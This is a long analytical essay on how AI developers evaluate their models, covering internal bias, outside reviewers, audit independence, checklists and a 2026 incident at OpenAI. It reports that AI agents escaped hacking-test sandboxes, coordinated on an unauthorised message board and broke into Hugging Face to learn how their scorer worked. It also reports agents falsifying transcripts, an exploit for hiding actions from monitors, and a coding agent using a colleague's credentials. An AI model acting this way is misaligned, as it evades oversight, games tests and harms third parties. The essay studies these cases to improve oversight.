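Mowshowitz complained that most of the system card consisted of Claude models evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, even when people had noticed something odd. He thought this release was probably acceptable, but he no longer trusted these procedures to reveal a good reason to stop a later one.

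Developers can't easily return to doing everything by hand. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". Anthropic still relied on automated audits for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Keeping a model away from its own tests will also get harder. Transformer reports that Claude had written more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June.

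The right precaution depends on the model's job. A model that repairs a test might, without any bad intent, make it skip runs that crash, and some of those runs could be dangerous. Staff can check for this by running the repaired test on an older model whose results they already know.

Anthropic's warning that AI graders may favour their own company's models has some experimental support. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a language model could recognise its own summaries, the more it tended to prefer them. An older model from the same company is a somewhat more independent grader, but it may share the new model's blind spots. People should therefore grade a random sample, and another company's model could grade the rest.

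### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in sandboxes designed to keep them off the internet. It left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In July 2026, agents got out of the sandboxes, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scorer worked.

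Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
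| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and closed the routes they knew about, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
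| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and connected the two incidents on 20 July |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but that the agents combined flaws nobody had known about. The validation was evidence that the sandbox could withstand the attacks its testers had thought of, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand others.

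OpenAI has published little about what its staff were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. METR did not examine how OpenAI had responded to the earlier signs, so any account of what staff assumed is an inference. On 27 June, the agents were taking a test that required them to hack software, so responders may have thought that aggressive behaviour was part of the test. They probably also assumed that the sandbox would hold no matter what the agents did inside it. The restart on 7 July suggests that staff thought closing the known routes had restored containment, but the agents found a new route the next day.

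The decision on 27 June resembles Vaughan's cycle, since staff noticed a warning, investigated it and carried on. But normalisation of deviance is only part of the explanation, because the warnings had lasted about two months, not years, and leaders can't get used to a warning whose significance nobody has explained to them. The gap between May and July fits at least as well with Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from the people who need it.

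Some employees may never have come to see the risk as normal. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The reporters saw messages, but their sources were anonymous. If the sources' account is accurate, familiarity with the models does not explain why the executives went ahead.

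OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring for such behaviour. The company accepts that its response was too slow. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in its technical report only that they "could have". By November, OpenAI was describing sandboxes as one layer of protection alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

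### Keeping the knowledge without the habit

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. NASA's history suggests that knowing about past accidents is not enough to prevent new ones. Even after the Challenger disaster killed seven people, NASA came to treat foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank as a routine maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard.

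Fixed limits help only if the people who want to proceed can't waive them on their own. NASA's launch constraint after the April 1985 flight was a sound response to a serious warning, but it did not stop any launches. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A restart deserves as much scrutiny as the first approval, because staff who have just repaired something naturally want to believe the repair worked.

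Developers also need to log anomalies along with the number of normal runs. When Thiokol's engineers argued about the cold on the night before Challenger's launch, they concentrated on the flights with damaged seals and saw no clear link with temperature. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley included the undamaged flights too. Of 23 earlier flights, all four launched below 65°F had damage to the main booster joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, roughly the temperature at Challenger's launch.

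For the coding agent, an entry might record that the agent used a colleague's credentials in 3 of 4,000 tasks, and that staff blame a misleading instruction. It should also record what result would show that explanation to be wrong once they correct the instruction, such as one more case in the next 4,000 tasks. Models under test must not be able to alter the log. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

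A complete log also helps when others make claims about a company's record. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Without a full log, no one could say how many of those incidents had the same cause.

A fresh reviewer can look at the log without having lived through the earlier anomalies. The reviewer should read the raw records and write down what looks alarming before hearing the team's explanations. Insiders can then correct misunderstandings like the one about PHASEONE.

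Rotating the people who judge a model regularly brings in some who are new to it, but research on financial auditing suggests that rotation has a drawback. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Carcello and Nagy found that fraud was more likely in the first three years after a company hired an audit firm, and found no evidence that it became more likely when the firm stayed for many years. New auditors may miss things because they don't yet know the business, although companies with something to hide may also be more likely to change auditors.

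The evidence about individual auditors is less favourable to long service. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that partners who had led the audit of a struggling Australian company for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might not survive. Another measure of audit quality, based on unusual accounting adjustments, showed no such decline. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that Chinese auditors corrected accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Partners may take more care when they know a successor will soon examine their work.

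These studies support replacing the person who leads the judgement while keeping most of the team. A developer could change its lead evaluator every three or four launches, have the old and new leads work on one launch together, and keep the specialists who know the tests. Outside reviewers who stay a long time also need to be rotated. ITPro reports that OpenAI has given four outside organisations deep access to its models and staff, and plans longer stays inside the company. Reviewers who stay longer will gain knowledge that METR's investigators lacked in August, but they may also get used to the same warning signs as OpenAI's own staff.

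## How pay, deadlines and loyalty bias internal evaluators, and what independent review corrects

A new lead evaluator may notice warning signs that colleagues have got used to, but still owns company shares and works to the same launch date. Such pressures can bias even an evaluator who has seen all the evidence and means to be fair.

Stock ownership is the easiest pressure to quantify. Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of the company's stock, and postponing a launch would lower its value by 3%. A finding that delays the launch would cost the evaluator $60,000 within weeks. If the evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe that makes the stock worthless at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from approving the launch is only $200. These figures are invented, but anyone who owns a lot of stock and thinks disaster is unlikely can similarly expect to lose far more money by delaying a launch than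 by approving it.

Evaluators also face pressures that can't be measured in money. A manager who wants the launch may decide the evaluator's next promotion, and the engineers whose filter failed a test may be the evaluator's friends. Belief in the company's mission affects even people who don't care about money, because an employee who thinks the world is safer with this company in the lead can see any delay as dangerous. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws on three years of alignment work at OpenAI to argue that people who have put a lot of time into building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its risks. If he is right, the judgments of safety staff need checking as much as anyone else's.

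### Bias in people who mean to be honest

Financial auditors face a similar conflict, because the company whose accounts they check also hires and pays them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the result "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argue that pressures to slant conclusions build up so gradually that most professionals don't notice them, and that motivated reasoning lets them feel impartial throughout. An auditor's sincere assurance is therefore weak evidence that they are independent.

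Their paper proposes a theory but does not test it, and some of its examples could also be explained by deliberate dishonesty. In 2000 the NASDAQ index fell by 41%, yet 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations to clients remained "strong buy", "buy" or "hold". The analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies the analysts rated. Some analysts may have believed their own advice, but others may have known it was wrong and kept quiet.

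Researchers can separate these explanations by asking people for private estimates and rewarding accuracy. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe such experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of participants read the same documents from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a car driver. In each pair, one participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge would award and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted about $14,500 more on average than those playing the driver.

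In a later version, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. Just 6% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their sides from the start. The bias seems to have entered mainly during reading. Warning participants about the bias did not help, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced failures to settle from 35% to 4%. An internal evaluator knows what the company hopes for before opening the results, so requiring a list of the weaknesses in the case for release will probably do more good than a training session on bias.

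Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore gave working auditors ambiguous accounting cases. The auditors were about 30% more likely to find that a company had followed the rules if they imagined that the company had hired them. A real client who had paid their firm for years might have had a larger effect.

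Mark Nelson, an accounting researcher, argued that people should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Neither side could cite a large experiment that had changed how real auditors worked.

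### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the readings.

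Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
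2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to recheck the auditors' readings. Each reading had a 20% chance of a recheck, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same spot.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

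The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the experiment, the same agencies took readings at a random sample of them, without using the results to reward or punish anyone.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

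Every treated plant got all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

The experiment also mainly concerns dishonesty, such as an auditor knowingly reporting a reading that was never taken. An evaluator who talks herself into a favourable interpretation of ambiguous results doesn't know that her report is unreliable. Rewards for accuracy may reduce that kind of bias less, since affiliation swayed people in the 2010 experiments despite such rewards. But those people kept their affiliation, while in Gujarat the plant no longer chose or paid the auditor. A developer that wants to copy the experiment should therefore not rely on rewards alone.

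| In Gujarat | At an AI developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An industry body draws the outside reviewer by lot from a list of qualified ones | For some work, only a few organisations qualify |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Developers pay into a shared fund before anyone knows the findings | Rivals have to agree to it |
| Surprise rechecks | A second team reruns or regrades a random fifth of the tests | It can recheck a score but not a holistic judgement |
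| Pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn bonuses for well-scored forecasts and for finding planted flaws | Staff may neglect whatever the bonus does not measure |

The rechecks are the easiest part to copy, because a developer can start them without anyone else's agreement. If an evaluator graded five results too generously, a random recheck of 20% of results has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them. A developer could also pay its evaluators in cash instead of shares, which would remove the $60,000 from the earlier example. Pollution is still easier to check, because a second agency can measure the same chimney again, whereas nobody can remeasure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

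### Boeing and delegated certification

Gujarat's regulator relied on auditors from outside the plant, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. Boeing itself selected and managed the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

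The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the new model. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present the MCAS software as a minor change. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but it found no sign that they had told the agency.

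Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, and 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, while 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A developer could run the same survey anonymously among its evaluators every year and send the results to its board. Boeing's survey had little effect on the MAX, though, so the board would also need to decide in advance how it would respond to a bad result.

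The FAA had a good reason to delegate certification work to Boeing's engineers, who knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did. AI developers rely on their own evaluators for the same reason. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept delegation, but a law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on its behalf. AI developers' evaluators are even less independent than Boeing's employees were, since they answer only to the company.

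### What is known about AI developers

Public evidence about these pressures at AI developers comes mostly from former employees, journalists and lawsuits, and most of it concerns OpenAI. This doesn't show that other developers are better, because their staff may have been less willing to talk.

The clearest figures on time pressure are about outside evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days before release. According to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got four days, although a voluntary standard for such testing suggests an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, says outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

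Much less is known about the time developers allow their own staff. Florida alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in one week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer. The suit also alleges, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, that the company's preparedness team later described the testing as "squeezed". A short evaluation can still be sound, but it leaves little time to follow up an odd result.

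Saunders writes that OpenAI gave departing staff agreements that threatened them with losing vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. He points out that OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then used such an agreement to keep that person from telling the public or the government. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in 2024, gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. According to The Decoder, Altman said OpenAI removed the clauses in May 2024. Employees can now speak after leaving without that threat, but those who stay still gain when the share price rises.

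Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned that same month. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and his team had struggled to get computing power. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes a June open letter in which current and former employees argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The head of the preparedness team moved to another job a month later, and his successor had also left the post by April 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI then put all its safety governance under the advisory group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. Short terms guard against overfamiliarity, but a leader who will need another job in the company next year may be reluctant to upset its executives.

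In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three accuse OpenAI of using a pretext to punish them for being outspoken or working with outsiders. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

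Outsiders can't tell who is right, since the company has published no evidence and the researchers may not know all its reasons for firing them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expects staff to speak less freely whatever happened. An evaluator who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired has reason to avoid all conversations of that kind.

### California's lawsuit

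California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the break-in was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate and withheld information from investigators. The state wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI works, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties.

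OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

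The complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these incidents are not confirmed attacks and that no court has ruled on any of the allegations. A prosecutor in such a case would probably allege a reckless culture whether the cause was recklessness or honest error, so the allegation alone is weak evidence of either. Internal emails and testimony would be much stronger evidence, and the suit may eventually make some public.

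### Critics inside the company

One remedy is a separate reporting line, so that an evaluator's pay and promotion depend on someone who isn't responsible for the launch. In 2003, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia recommended that NASA set up an engineering authority that got its funding directly from headquarters, controlled all waivers of technical requirements and had no responsibility for schedule or cost.

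Credit ratings provide some evidence that a separate reporting line helps. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a single rating agency, where one team had a business role in rating complex debt and another monitored the ratings. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The monitors may have had other advantages, such as newer data. Still, the result suggests that a separate reporting line may help even when both teams work for the same company, as these did.

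The job of Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team is to criticise the capability reports. Its members succeed by finding faults, so they have less reason to defend a report than the people who wrote it. But they presumably share the writers' belief in the mission, and executives can set their criticism aside. Saunders objected that OpenAI's chief executive could likewise overrule its advisory group. The critics would have more influence if an executive who rejected a serious objection had to answer it in writing and send the objection and the answer to the board.

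Companies also need to protect employees who dissent when it isn't their job to do so. Evaluators should be able to attach a dissent to the safety judgement without a manager editing it, and to keep their vested shares whatever the dissent says. Before dismissing someone who has recently dissented, a company could have to give its reasons in writing to the employee and the board's safety committee. If OpenAI's account is correct, doing this in October would have given it a much better answer to Korbak's complaint.

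When nobody at a company objects to a launch, assigning someone to argue against it may not replace sincere dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to disagree. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. Related work by Nemeth and colleagues suggests that a devil's advocate can prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already hold, perhaps because they feel they have considered the other side.

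An assigned critic still seems better than no critic. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. Before assigning a critic, though, a developer should look for an employee who really doubts the model and ask that person to present the case against release. If it can't find one among several hundred employees, it might ask whether they feel free to voice doubts.

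In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly, and each member privately writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). For the coding agent, the team might be told, "It is three months after launch, and the agent has destroyed a customer's records. What happened?" One engineer might write that a contractor gave the agent live credentials, a case nobody had thought to test. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan can do so by answering the question, without having to play a role.

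Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 on students judging a plan for responding to a flu epidemic. It reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. The plan might have been good, so the students' lower confidence does not show that they judged it better. The possible failures listed in a premortem are therefore more useful to a developer than the drop in confidence, because staff can test them.

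### METR's review of Anthropic, step by step

Internal critics can't remove a bias that the whole company shares. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is one of the best-documented attempts to correct such a bias from outside. The review's findings on the staff survey led to two expected corrections.

The review began on 6 March, about a month after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished document with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of its research, and the survey questions. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also used material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. Publication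 followed on 8 May.

METR judged each main claim on whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It then graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor objection was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant one created real uncertainty about a claim but did not change the main conclusion, and a critical one would probably have overturned it.

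A mutual nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could have told readers about any removals, but there were none. Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR wants to drop the general veto in future and let developers request only redactions.

A developer's veto over publication doesn't automatically make a favourable review less informative, because the developer would have published that review anyway. It does if reviewers soften their criticism to avoid the veto, or if the developer can commission several reviews and release only the best. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound safety arguments and 40% of unsound ones. An unsound argument is then 0.5 times as likely to be approved as a sound one. If the developer commissions three independent reviews and publishes only an approval,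 readers will see one for 99% of sound arguments and 78% of unsound ones. That likelihood ratio rises to 0.79, so the published approval is weaker evidence that the argument is sound.

METR's terms partly guarded against this. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared. Anthropic also let METR publish significant criticism, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not use the veto as a threat. The timing was a bigger weakness, because a review published in May could improve the next risk report but not the decision to release this model.

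### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work within the developer for weeks or months, which lets them examine a model before its release. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September 2026 with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will have access similar to an employee's. NPR points out that Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, and that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest. American regulators tried to tackle the same problem in 2000, when accounting firms earned consulting fees from companies they audited. Moore and colleagues describe how the firms lobbied until the proposed limits were reduced mainly to a requirement to disclose the fees.

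Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's arrangement. OpenAI had been giving outside groups early versions of its models to test since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. From 21 July to 11 August it also ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

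On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that follow training. Goodfire will use interpretability tools to help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training. The table compares the terms of Apollo's work with those of two earlier reviews.

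| | METR's review of Anthropic | METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo's assessment at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Nine weeks to publication | Three weeks | Four months |
| Reviewers | A small team | Two researchers | Six |
| Access | Unpublished documents and a chat channel | Code, documents and some technical staff | Agreed models, data and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
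| Publication | Anthropic could redact or veto, and METR could disclose redactions | A broad summary of a 61-page report, with no independent right to disclose redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |

Apollo's terms improve on the pilot's in one important way, because OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or remove information simply because it is unfavourable. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can still withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which would tell readers that something is missing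 but not what it is.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages, and none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The three dismissed researchers also consider the terms a retreat. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and in 2027 Transluce may study how test results affect release decisions. That study would come closest to examining whether deadlines and pay bias the company's judgements.

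### How independent outsiders are

Outside reviewers usually don't own the developer's shares or depend on it for promotion, but they do depend on it for access. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But according to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

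METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure is a weak remedy. Church and Kuang (2009) note in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* that disclosing a conflict may make bias worse, because people can feel entitled to act on a conflict once they have been honest about it. Readers also can't tell from a disclosure how far to adjust the conclusion.

The developer still chooses its reviewers, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system, and has a lot of influence over what they examine and for how long. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A reviewer who objects to four days of testing can refuse the work, but the developer may then release the model without the review.

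Outside reviewers also know less than the companies' staff. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's report, and it lacked the expertise to check deeply whether AI research would be automated before those fields were. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants and on AI evaluation for the British government, thinks anyone with enough expertise will probably have met some of the companies' staff. If so, a rule against any connection would exclude most qualified reviewers.

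Even so, outside reviewers' record in 2026 is fairly good. METR publicly disputed the reasoning in Anthropic's report while Anthropic held a veto, and two visiting researchers found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks. Outside reviewers' main weakness is a lack of knowledge, which employees can reduce by explaining the model's history. Shared loyalty is harder to fix, because employees can't regain the detachment they had before joining.

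The dependence on access needs a different remedy, and the Gujarat experiment suggests assigning reviewers at random and paying them from a shared fund. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems. That is probably enough for random assignment in common work such as biological red-teaming, but few of them could study a model's internals during training. For that kind of review, the developer could still predict who the reviewer would be, but an outside body could at least set the fee, the minimum number of days and the right to publish before the work began.

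## Using checklists in a safety review

Outside reviewers with four days to test a model, and employees with a launch date to meet, can skip a step they know they should take. A checklist takes little effort to use and protects against this. It lists steps the team already knows about, and someone must confirm each one before the work goes on.

A checklist can also give junior staff a reason to speak up. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a programme in 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan. Nurses used a short list of hygiene steps to check doctors inserting catheters, and could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Within 18 months, bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The programme had no comparison group and changed other things too, so the list may not explain the whole drop. But it is easier for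 a nurse to point to a list than to criticise a senior doctor, and a newly hired evaluator is in much the same position.

A completed checklist doesn't show whether an argument is good. If an item reads "The team has explained why the tests resemble real use", a reviewer can tick it whether the explanation is good or bad.

### Two results from surgery

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. They confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduced themselves by name and role, and counted the sponges. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The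 complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%.

It isn't clear why complications fell. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the incision, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But at one hospital in a high-income country, that share was 94% before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, so better compliance with the six steps can't explain the drop there. Teams may have benefited from talking to one another before they started, or they may have taken more care because they knew they were being monitored. Haynes and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations, although they found that having an observer in the room did not account for the improvement.

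*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by David Urbach and colleagues, reports a much larger test. It compared the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals adopted checklists, using records of more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both changes. The study had enough patients to detect a reduction as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths had almost halved, because its margin of error allowed for a cut of at most about 20% in the odds of death.

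Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, thought the most likely explanation was that many teams weren't really using the list. The Ontario hospitals had to publish how often they used it and reported using it in almost every operation, but those were their own figures. The eight hospitals also had more help. Each had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and received training and feedback on its weaknesses before it started using the list.

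Another possible explanation is that the 2009 study, which had no comparison hospitals, exaggerated the checklist's benefit. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. In the study's four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate had fallen only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

A Norwegian trial suggests that the checklist can reduce complications. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which five surgical specialties began using it, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could again have been chance. The wider evidence is mixed, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies. In one American study it covers, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but those after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, though that rise could have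 been chance.

This evidence suggests that a checklist can help when trained staff use it as intended, but that ordering people to complete one may achieve little beyond getting it completed. Readers therefore learn very little about an AI developer's safety reviews from a report that it completed 100% of its release checklist.

### How pilots go through a list without checking

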